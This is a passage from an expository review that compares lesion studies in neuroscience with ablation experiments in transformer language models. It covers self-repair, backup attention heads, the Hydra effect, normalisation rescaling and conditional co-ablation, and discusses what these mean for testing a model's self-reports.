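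Some replies to Farah accepted this point but disputed what followed from it. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) argued that many neuropsychologists had already dropped the locality assumption, and that one can drop it without accepting distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern over many units. That seems right, because damage spreads through interactions between units, and a network with a single unit for each concept can have many such interactions.

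Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked how Farah's models violate encapsulation or locality. The answer depends on what "function as before" means. Each surviving functional unit works as before in the sense that it still adds up its inputs by the same rule, but its output is different, and a patient's performance depends on the output.

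### Diaschisis

In the 1870s Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard proposed that part of what a patient loses after a brain lesion comes from the lesion's effects on distant parts of the brain. His colleagues were indifferent at best. In 1914 Constantin von Monakow published his fullest account of the phenomenon, which he named diaschisis. *Diaschisis* (Carrera and Tononi, 2014) summarises his definition: a lesion interrupts connections to a distant region, that region becomes less excitable, and the effect wears off with time.

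For the next fifty years neurologists applied the concept too readily to symptoms that the lesion did not explain. Some of those symptoms may have come from swelling or from poor blood supply around the lesion. Brain imaging, from the late 1970s on, gave mixed results. In one patient a stroke in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, caused severe amnesia, and a scan showed reduced glucose use in the posterior cingulate cortex, an intact region connected to the thalamus. That fits von Monakow's idea well. But damage to one side of the cortex can also lower metabolism in the opposite half of the cerebellum, and nobody has found a definite symptom that goes with it, so a measurable change in an intact region doesn't show that the change causes the patient's difficulties.

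Carrera and Tononi think that changes in the connections between distant regions match symptoms more consistently. In eleven patients with strokes on the right side of the cortex, activity in the left and right parietal lobes became less coordinated, and the less coordinated it was, the worse the patients' attention problems were. The coordination later returned to normal. Even here, diaschisis is hard to separate from the brain's compensation for the damage, because reorganisation may begin almost as soon as the damage occurs.

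A study of four patients with damage to Broca's area is especially relevant to ablation. While they read, an undamaged region in the temporal lobe responded less than normal. In one patient, however, the same region did respond during a task about word meanings. The region apparently still worked and lacked only the input it normally receives during reading. An experimenter who tested only reading could easily have concluded that it was damaged.

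### Different structures, same ability

Intact regions can also hide damage by taking over a damaged region's work, as the left hand does for Chater's injured fruit picker. Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that different structures can produce the same result. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* gives the example of lifting a cup with either hand.

*Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biology, reserves "redundancy" for identical components with identical functions, and uses "degeneracy" for components whose functions only partly overlap. The difference affects which tests can reveal a loss. The two routes for reading aloud, an example also used in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, illustrate this. Either route can pronounce "mint", but only whole-word recognition gets "pint" right, and only the spelling rules can handle an invented word such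 as "vint". A test made up of words like "mint" would miss the loss of either route, but a test that also included words like "pint" and "vint" would catch it. If the brain had two identical copies of one route, no choice of words would reveal the loss of one copy, except perhaps in a test so demanding that it needed both.

Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why degeneracy is hard to find in people. If a healthy person activates several systems at once, a brain scan cannot show that each would be enough on its own. A patient who has lost only one of them may perform normally, so the loss goes unnoticed. Price and Friston therefore propose alternating between brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage. A researcher might scan a patient who has kept an ability despite brain damage, note which regions are active, and then look for patients who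 have also lost those regions.

Two structures are degenerate if either can do the same job. Both may do it all the time, or one may stay idle until the other fails. For a language model's self-report, only the first case is the kind of redundancy that offers an alternative explanation to self-repair.

### Silencing a region and destroying it

Brains also readjust after damage, so a result can depend on when the experimenter tests. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that silencing a region for a short time did more harm than destroying it permanently.

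Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had shown that trained rats could still do this five to ten days after losing their motor cortex, a region that neuroscientists usually associate with controlling movement. But when the researchers temporarily silenced the motor cortex of five trained rats by injecting it with the drug muscimol, the rats' performance fell sharply. Stimulating the region with light also disrupted the skill, even though the stimulation was too weak to make a resting rat move.

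One rat received both treatments. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky, the senior researcher, had accidentally damaged the rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy that part completely. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

Experiments on zebra finches gave the same result in a circuit that neuroscientists understand better. The timing of a male finch's courtship song depends on a region called HVC, which receives excitatory signals from another region, Nif. Five birds that lost Nif on both sides resumed singing two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. When the experimenters instead silenced Nif with the drug muscimol, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. Adult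 finches also sing like this after losing HVC. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC did not cause the change.

The experimenters destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC, to see what happens in the first hours. They tried this in eleven birds and destroyed more than 80% of the region in four. HVC's background activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, and even during songs that sounded normal, HVC's activity was very different from before. By the second day the song was reliably back to its old form, and by the third the remaining difference in HVC's activity was no larger than the normal drift of the recordings. HVC's activity changed more when more of Nif was destroyed, so it is unlikely that the electric current itself caused the change.

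A simulation suggests how HVC might recover without outside help. It treats HVC as a chain of neurons in which each link sets off the next. When the input from Nif stops, many neurons no longer reach their firing threshold, so activity moves along the chain more slowly and often dies out early. If the neurons gradually lower their thresholds, the chain works again. As in the simulation, the birds' songs slowed down and broke off early after the damage, and both problems faded over the next few days. Otchy and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could have produced the same recovery.

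A region's role in a behaviour is permissive if the behaviour needs the region to be active but gets no essential information from it. The role is instructive if the region supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif appears to be permissive when a finch sings a song it already knows. It may well be instructive at other times, since a young finch needs it to learn a song by imitation. Giulio Tononi, who took no part in the study, told The Scientist that one could have suspected such effects on distant regions, but nobody had shown them so explicitly.

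An animal that practises after an injury may learn the skill again, so withholding practice was essential to the argument. The rats had no access to the task before their test, and the birds that lost Nif on both sides did not sing for the first day. The four birds in the recording experiment began singing after about an hour, so their recovery alone would not rule out relearning.

But a lack of practice does not rule out a switch to another circuit that could already produce the behavior. Scientific American's account assumes that such a switch requires practice, yet someone with an injured right hand can lift a cup with the left without practicing. In the finches, HVC's own earlier pattern returned, which is good evidence against a switch. There is no comparable recording for the rats, because researchers had not yet worked out which circuits produce the lever-pressing skill.

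The table sets out what an experimenter could expect to see for each role a region might play.

| What the region normally does for the ability | Soon after the damage | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information that nothing else can | The ability fails | It still fails, unless the animal relearns it |
| Keeps another circuit active enough to work | The ability fails | It recovers as that circuit readjusts |
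| Supplies information that another region can also supply | The ability may fail or survive | It works |
| Nothing | The ability survives | It works |

If an ability fails soon after damage and then recovers, the region therefore had some role in it, but this pattern doesn't show which one. If the ability never fails, the region may do nothing for it, or another region may have taken over before anyone tested.

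### When damage helps

Brain damage sometimes improves an ability. The neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur reviewed such cases in 1996 under the name "paradoxical functional facilitation". *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* describes an experiment in which 82% of patients with damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes solved a type of matchstick puzzle that only 43% of healthy people solved. A plausible explanation is that networks in the brain compete, and losing one gives another more influence. The result doesn't show that the function of the frontal lobes is to stop people solving such puzzles.

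A second injury can undo the effects of a first. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* describes experiments on cats in which damaging the cortex impaired visual attention, and then damaging the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, restored it. It also describes a patient with damage to the right parietal lobe who ignored things on the left until a later lesion in the left frontal lobe corrected the problem. One explanation is that the second lesion removed a source of inhibition.

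*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* found the same kind of effect in a network of 19 artificial neurons with fixed connections, so the effect does not require a brain that can reorganise itself. The simulated evolution that built the network had left a disruptive input in place and added a feedback loop to cancel it. Suppose, as a simpler example, that the correct output is 10 and three parts contribute +10, +4 and −4. Removing the −4 part changes the output to 14, and removing the +4 part as well brings it back to 10. An experimenter who removed only the −4 part would find that the correct output depends on it, although a network with neither part would work just as well.

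Farah and McClelland may have found a milder example. When they destroyed 80% of the connections from names to visual knowledge, their network matched 66% of non-living things with their names. When they destroyed all of those connections, it matched 80%. They suggest that the surviving connections fed noise into the visual units. But the standard errors are 6 or 7 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

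### What carries over to a frozen network

A language model's weights do not change while it answers questions, so only some of this applies to it, but remote effects do. The weights in Farah and McClelland's network were also fixed when they tested it, and its intact units still produced the wrong activity. Removing one attention head from a transformer likewise changes the input to every later layer.

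Damage spreads in a more orderly way in a transformer than in a brain. While a transformer processes a fixed text, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, so an ablation cannot affect anything upstream of it. Brain regions often have connections in both directions, so damage to one region can also affect the regions that send it input. Once a transformer starts writing, an ablation can affect its earlier layers too. If the ablation changes a word of the answer, that word becomes input to the first layer, and every layer may behave differently from then on.

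Degeneracy also carries over if training has already produced the alternative route. Paradoxical facilitation carries over too, as the network of 19 neurons shows. Later layers may also offset part of a loss within the same run, which is called self-repair.

A frozen model, however, cannot recover over time. It has no thresholds that drift back over days, and it does not find new ways of coping over weeks, as patients do. It may try another approach within one conversation, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless someone supplies the text again. Every ablation result is therefore comparable to the finches' songs on muscimol, not to their songs two days after surgery. If a self-report fails after an ablation, the missing part may have supplied the information behind the report, or later layers may only have depended on its usual background signal.

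Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation can partly show whether a head's role is only permissive, and neuroscientists have no easy equivalent. If a report fails when the experimenter sets the head's output to zero but survives when the experimenter replaces it with the head's average output, the role may be only permissive. This works only if the average carries no information that the report needs, such as the fact that the text is a question about the model's knowledge.

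### Retraining after damage

Further training can help a damaged model recover. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed the neurons most associated with particular concepts from small language models, then retrained the models to label names in text. Performance recovered quickly. The concepts reappeared in other neurons, including some in earlier layers and some that already responded to similar meanings. So an ability can look unchanged after retraining even though it has moved to a different part of the model.

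Such a recovery could mean that the model relearned the material, or that the material had survived in the weights and training made it usable again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested which was true using a method similar to withholding practice from a rat. They took models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove certain facts, and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the retraining set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the facts had survived in the weights. The figure may be quite different for ablation, which deletes whole parts of a model instead of adjusting its weights.

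Experiments on self-reports would need the same precaution. Suppose an experimenter ablates part of a model, finds that its reports about its own knowledge are no longer accurate, and retrains it on ordinary text with no questions about the model. If the reports become accurate again, practice at making them cannot be the reason. If the text did include such questions, the model may only have learned which answers to give.

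## Why does a transformer's output often survive the loss of a part that was contributing?

Researchers found self-repair by accident while working out how GPT-2 Small completes one kind of sentence. GPT-2 Small is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences. One starts "When Mary and John went to the store" and continues "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". They scored each prompt by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

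A model can get the right answer by finding the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. The researchers found 26 heads that produce most of the behavior in roughly this way. Some detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Others carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it keeps three "name mover" heads from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. Two more heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, possibly because this makes confident mistakes less likely.

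Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once by mean ablation. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names, so the heads lost just what they wrote about the particular names. The gap shrank by only 5%. Other heads were now raising the logit of the right name, and the researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

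In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads already behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends mostly to the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Having different parts that can do the same job is closer to what biologists call degeneracy than to strict redundancy, which would mean spare copies. The list of backups was also incomplete. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose gaps in their account, and found some whose removal affected the 26 heads on their own very differently from the whole model, by up to 3.09 logits.

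Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three name movers reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the eight backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backups at the output they produce in the intact model, and the gap shrank by a further 0.57 logits. So the backups' response does protect the answer. The further loss is only about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had added, presumably because other parts responded when the backups could not.

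### Direct and total effect

The name movers contributed a lot to the answer, yet removing them cost little. Two different measures of a part's importance are involved. Write $c$ for what the part outputs in the intact model, $\tilde c$ for what the experimenter puts in its place, and $m(c)$ for everything the later parts write when the part outputs $c$. The logit of interest, $y$, depends on both. Then

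$$\text{direct effect} = y(c,\, m(c)) - y(\tilde c,\, m(c)),$$

$$\text{total effect} = y(c,\, m(c)) - y(\tilde c,\, m(\tilde c)).$$

The direct effect is the loss when the later parts write exactly what they wrote before. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the loss when the later parts respond to the change. The two formulas differ only in that the total effect uses $m(\tilde c)$ where the direct effect uses $m(c)$, so any gap between the two effects comes from the later parts.

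A head's total effect can be larger or smaller than its direct effect. The heads that detect the second "John" add almost nothing directly to the logit of "Mary", but the name movers depend on them, so their total effect is larger. One would expect most parts to behave this way, since removing a part should also harm whatever relied on it. The name movers' total effect is smaller than their direct effect, and the difference is the self-repair.

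An experimenter can estimate a part's direct effect without removing it. Each logit is a sum of contributions, so they can take the part's output, scaled by the intact model's normalisation, and multiply it by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Measuring the total effect requires running the model again with the part removed.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two measures in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts, averaging over 15 of these to reduce noise. They measured the change in the logit of the word the intact model ranked first. For most prompts and layers, the total effect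 was smaller than the direct effect.

To find out why, "The Hydra Effect" calculated every later layer's contribution before and after each ablation. In its first example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The paper names this effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. It acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because an existing head grows in importance rather than a new one appearing, and the repair is incomplete.

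At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The study's best-known figure, 92% at layer 23, measures how predictable the compensation was, not how complete it was. The more a prompt depended on attention layer 23, the more the later layers made up when it was removed, and a straight line relating the two accounted for 92% of the variance. For every layer past the thirteenth, the slope of the corresponding line was below one, so on average some of the loss remained.

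Compensation was harder to see at both ends of the model. Early attention layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because later layers depend on the early layers' output. The last layers' effects were almost entirely direct, because few layers come after them.

### Adding more, or erasing less

The later layers made up for the loss in two ways. Some attention layers added more to the answer than before. Many late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the top word, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Attention accounted for much of the response to ablations in the earlier layers. By layer 22 the MLPs accounted for more of it, and at layer 23 for nearly all. So the most predictable compensation in the study came mostly from layers lowering the logit less, and hardly at all from layers taking over the lost layer's job.

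The paper illustrates the difference with a toy model. A part outputs $x$, which in the intact model equals some input $u$, and a later part adds a response $f$:

$$y = x + f(x, u).$$

For erasure, $f = -x$. For self-repair, $f = 0$ when $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. With $u = 3$, the two cases work out as follows.

| | Intact ($x = 3$) | Ablated ($x = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $3 - 3 = 0$ | $0 - 0 = 0$ |
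| Self-repair | $3 + 0 = 3$ | $0 + 3 = 3$ |

In both rows the part has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0. But in the first row the output never benefited from the part, because the later part cancelled its entire direct effect.

Erasure in a real model is partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a part that adds to a logit and a later part that cancels 70% of the addition. If the first part adds 1 to the logit, the net gain is 0.3. Removing the first part leaves the second with nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The usual calculation counts the other 0.7 as repaired, although nothing has replaced the missing part.

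The total effect of 0.3 is a fair estimate of how much the removed part contributed to the answer if the later part is a counterweight, which was already opposing the signal. The estimate is far too low if the later part is a backup that took over after the removal, because the intact model was relying on the removed part for the whole amount. Ablation alone gives the same number in both cases, so an experimenter has to check what the later parts wrote before the damage to tell which case applies.

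Rushing and Nanda traced some of the erasure to single neurons. They ablated one late head of Llama-7B and looked at the tokens on which it mattered most. On more than 40% of these tokens, one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. That neuron varied with the text. For a head in the much smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. A large share of the other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that mostly cancelled out, so these few neurons are only part of the explanation.

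### Single heads and ordinary text

Whole layers are large targets, and prompts about facts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time on the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the word that actually came next. They define

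$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_\text{head},$$

where both terms are changes caused by the ablation. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word. Its output on unrelated text will add roughly nothing, so the change in its direct effect is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Since the change in the logit is the total effect with its sign reversed, this is the same as subtracting the total effect from the direct effect.

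Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so the researchers concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers of every model, the remaining parts made up some of the effect lost when the head was ablated. This repair was usually incomplete, and ablating the head still did a little harm on average.

Self-repair varies widely around those averages from one word to the next. For two heads in Pythia-410M that showed clear self-repair on average, the amount on individual words ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Another head in the same model often made a sizeable contribution, but the size of that contribution barely predicted how much removing the head would hurt the prediction. The formula can also give a negative result for a head that was helping.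 Rushing and Nanda regard that as breakage, where later parts do worse because of the damage.

They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree and argue that later parts respond to a lost signal in fixed proportions that exist before any damage. Either way, a single question such as "Do you know the story of Cinderella?" is a poor test of whether a self-report has been repaired. If self-reports behave like these next words, damage from the same ablation could be fully repaired on that question and hardly at all on a question about Snow White.

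### Repair by normalisation

Part of the repair comes from the last normalisation step rather than from later heads or MLP layers. If an ablation shortens the final residual stream vector, this step divides the vector by a smaller number, so everything still in the stream has a larger effect on the output.

Suppose the ablated head is in the last layer, so that no other part can respond to it. Call the final stream $r$, the divisor $S$, and the output vector for the correct word $w$. The intact logit is $\ell = r \cdot w / S$. If the ablation changes the stream by $d$ and the divisor to $S'$, the new logit is $(r + d) \cdot w / S'$. Subtracting the first from the second gives

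$$\Delta\ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_\text{head}, \qquad \Delta\text{DE}_\text{head} = \frac{d \cdot w}{S}.$$

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor enough for $S/S'$ to be 1.03. The first term is then 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, and the second is 1.03 × (−0.5) = −0.515, so the logit falls by about 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they match the earlier example of a head that contributes 0.5 and whose removal lowers the logit by 0.2, and all of the repair here comes from rescaling.

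Parts that support the same prediction tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the vector. Replacing its output with output from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the lost length. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the LayerNorm divisor shrank about 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

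Zero ablation often has the largest effect because it also removes the head's average output. Zeroing the output of another head in that model's last layer sometimes raised the logit of a word the head had been supporting. Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel, so only the normalisation came after this head, and it must have caused the increase. For at least one head in GPT-2 Small, however, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

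Normalisation can't turn a "No" into a "Yes", because it multiplies both logits by about the same factor. If that factor is 1.03, a lead of 4 logits becomes 4.12, whichever answer is ahead. This can make a damaged model's answer look more confident than the surviving parts would make it without this scaling.

How much of all self-repair comes from normalisation is less clear. Rushing and Nanda estimated that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. To get a usable average they had to cap the value for each token between 0% and 100%, and they treat the result as a sign that the effect exists and not as a precise measurement. Later studies mostly found less:

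- In GPT-2 XL, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed ten heads that retrieve names. Normalisation supplied about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair.
- When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed in GPT-2 Small, the backup name movers' importance still grew about 80% as much after the name movers were gone.
- Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the responses they checked in models judging statements true or false.

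These results conflict less than they seem to. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of one word, and rescaling multiplies that whole logit. The later studies mostly measured the gap between two answers' logits, which is often smaller, so the same rescaling adds less to it. The gap is also the relevant measure for a yes-or-no self-report.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the models a little after each replacement. The models' predictions on ordinary text got only slightly worse. The usual estimate of a head's direct effect holds the divisor fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, the gap between this estimate and the effect measured with a changing divisor was 49% of the latter's average size. Without normalisation, the two agreed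 exactly. So some of what counts as self-repair in a normal model depends on whether "direct effect" is defined to let the divisor change. In a model with no normalisation, any repair would have to come from later heads and MLP layers.

### Do larger models repair less?

Gupta and colleagues returned to the name-completion task with six Pythia models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. Ten heads may contribute much to the answer in one model and little in another, which makes the models difficult to compare. The researchers therefore chose ablations that removed a similar direct contribution from each model, about 0.8 logits, and tested them on 2,000 new prompts. They also repeated the test with two groups of heads held at their outputs from the intact model, the later heads that had responded most and the heads that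 suppress the answer.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss in the gap between names | Loss with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative loss means the right name's lead grew slightly after the damage. The three smaller models fully made up for the heads' contribution, while the three larger ones lost more than half of it.

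Much of the difference between the models comes from heads that suppress the right name. Before any damage, two such heads in the 410M model lowered the name's lead by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the lead's final size. Two in the 12B model lowered it by only 0.2. These heads suppress less when the name disappears from the residual stream, so the model with more suppression recovers more of the lead. The remaining heads also offset less of the loss in the larger models. In the 410M model, they offset about 80% of the loss left after the suppression eased, compared with 9% in the 12B model.

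The last column shows that the larger models' later heads were still useful. With those heads held fixed, the three largest models lost more than the direct contribution that was removed, so the damage must have made other parts worse as well. The response in the 12B model was also spread over many more heads, and some of their changes may have cancelled one another, though Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

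Size seems to affect how much a model repairs itself, but nobody can yet predict from it how much repair to expect in the much larger models that people usually ask about themselves. Gupta and colleagues found that repair also declined with size in the OPT family of models. However, Pythia-6.9B made up only about a third of its loss, while Chinchilla 7B, which is about the same size, restored around 70% at its middle layers. The two experiments differ in the task, the kind of ablation, the amount removed and the measure.

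The same study shows that repair also occurs when a part is only degraded. Storing the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at only 4 bits per weight, using a deliberately crude method, reduced the heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits but the gap between the names by only 0.54. A quantized model may therefore contain parts that no longer work normally even if its overall performance is almost normal.

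### Why would training produce self-repair?

Nobody removes heads from a chatbot while people are using it, so the ability to compensate for their loss has no obvious use. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that a network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. A model trained this way would benefit from having backups. But dropout isn't necessary for this ability, because Chinchilla 7B also has it and Google DeepMind trained that model without dropout.

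Dropout is therefore not necessary, though it may strengthen the effect in models that use it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the name-completion task increased the self-repair of one of GPT-2 Small's name movers. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backups are responsible, but it did not test either explanation.

McGrath and colleagues offered another conjecture, "natural dropout". Training might occasionally break a part by accident, and a model that could tolerate the damage would do better. There is no direct evidence for this.

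Rushing and Nanda prefer an explanation in which no part of the model has to detect damage or exist to repair it. On the *iterative inference* hypothesis, each layer updates the residual stream in a way that improves the model's current prediction. Suppose several heads can copy a name. The first to read a stream that still lacks the name copies it, and the resulting change in the stream keeps later heads from copying it too. If an experimenter removes that first head, the name is still missing when the next capable head reads the stream, so that head copies it instead.

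The evidence for this is suggestive. GPT-2 Small's backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text even without ablation. They also start copying names when an experimenter gives them the earlier version of the stream that the name movers read. And when Rushing and Nanda added one GPT-2 Medium head's output back into its own input, the head contributed less, as expected if its output marks the job as done. But heads that continue a repeated sequence don't seem to benefit from repair, and some of the name-completion circuit depends on particular heads acting in a particular order, so at best the hypothesis applies to some jobs.

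Layers also correct one another in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of each layer's output in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers wrote partly in the opposite direction to the layer just before. When the researchers doubled the earlier layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that output, the next layer often wrote partly in the same direction as the missing output, which looks like repair. They suggest that one layer adds several possible meanings for a word and the next removes those that don't fit, but they have not tested this directly.

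Such corrections would produce some self-repair as a side effect. They can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern is absent in GPT-2, the family in which researchers discovered the backup heads. Gupta and colleagues have a related idea, that suppression may exist to correct an excessive lead for the right name. In the four smaller Pythia models, this lead was larger partway through the layers than at the end. The two largest models had no such excess and little suppression. Across stages of training, the excess and the suppression broadly rose and fell together, but the researchers did not intervene during training to test whether one causes the other.

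Some repair may also be a side effect of the experiment. An ablation can produce patterns of activity that no text would, and a model's response to them need not serve any function. The repair by normalisation seems to be such a side effect, since it results from dividing by a smaller number.

### Predicting a word and reporting on oneself

All of these experiments measured how well a model predicts a word or judges a statement about the world. A "Yes" to a question about Cinderella is also a predicted word, so an experimenter could calculate direct and total effects for it in the same way. But this would capture only the last step. If a model checks whether it knows something, the parts that check may influence the answer only through later layers and have almost no direct effect on "Yes". Rushing and Nanda warn that the mechanisms they found may not extend to such indirect effects, because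 they studied only the repair of direct effects.

It is also unclear whether models have backup parts for self-reports. Copying a name is useful in almost any text, so training is likely to produce many heads that can do it. Ordinary text provides far less training in reporting what the model knows, so there may be few parts that do this, if any.

In the name-completion task, the next word should be "Mary" after any ablation, so restoring its logit is always an improvement. But damage to the model can change the right answer to a question about the model itself. If an ablation has destroyed the model's knowledge of Cinderella, later layers that restore the logit of "Yes" are restoring an answer that is now false.

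## Does damage switch the compensation on, or was it acting all along?

When a later part of a model makes up for a lost one, it may have been idle until the damage, or it may have been responding to the lost part's signal all along. Gong and colleagues (2026) describe dormant backups that become active when an ablation removes the parts that normally do the job. Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue that the later parts respond to the signal in the same fixed proportion whether or not the model is damaged, so nothing becomes active.

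An ablation doesn't change the other parts' weights, so on either account a later part responds to the signal by the same rule before and after the damage. The accounts differ on how the part responds to small dips from the signal's normal level. With a steady response, it would already contribute slightly more after a small dip, while with a threshold it would contribute nothing extra until the signal had fallen far enough.

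### Searching for parts that matter only after damage

Gong and colleagues call their method conditional co-ablation. The experimenter chooses a set of parts, $S$, and measures the effect of removing some other part $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once after removing $S$. The score is the growth in that effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u).$$

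Here $z_0$ is the list of logits from the intact model, and the other subscripts show which parts are missing. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by taking its variance across the vocabulary, weighting each word by the probability the intact model gives it, and averaging over prompts. A part that matters equally with and without $S$ scores zero, even if it matters a great deal. A high score means the part became more important once $S$ was gone.

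The method was tested on the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, with the three name movers as $S$. Removing the name movers lowers the correct name's lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28, and removing the eight known backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads together lowers it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each head alone (0.67). For random sets of the same size, the joint loss roughly equals the sum.

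The excess shows that the two groups compensate for each other, but not whether the backups respond gradually or suddenly. In a simplified example that ignores all other parts, the name movers add 2.5 logits and the backups add 0.6, rising to 1.7 when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers then lowers the total by 1.4, removing the backups lowers it by 0.6, and removing both lowers it by 3.1, well above the sum of 2.0. These totals would be the same whether the backups rose from 0.6 to 1.7 in small steps or in one jump.

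### Why single parts can mislead

In the intact model, a dormant backup can look exactly like a part that has nothing to do with the task. Gong and colleagues prove this with a toy model in which the strength of the right answer is

$$q + (1-q)\,a_b.$$

The variable $q$ is 1 when the main parts are present and 0 when they are missing, and $a_b$ is defined the same way for the backup. The model also has an irrelevant part that is as active as the backup but does not appear in the formula.

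| | Neither removed | Backup removed | Irrelevant part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parts present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Main parts missing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

While the main parts are present, removing the backup or nudging its activity up or down changes nothing, and the same is true of the irrelevant part. Any score that uses only a part's activity, its ablation effect and the output's sensitivity to it must therefore give both parts the same value. The two parts differ only in the second row.

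The proof covers only those three measurements, and an intact model can contain other clues. In GPT-2 Small, the known backups tend to be active on the same prompts as the name movers. They also put 19% of their attention on the right name at the end of the prompt, compared with 3% for other heads. An experimenter can identify the backups quite well from either fact without any ablation, but using the second requires already knowing what a name mover looks like.

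### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues report how often each method ranks a known backup head above a head that is not a backup. Guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scores 0.941, while the best method that examines single heads in the intact model scores 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers scores 0.758, so most of conditional co-ablation's gain over the single-head method comes from subtracting the effect each head had before the removal. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers scores 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name scores 0.96. Even conditional co-ablation puts only four of the eight known backups in its top eight.

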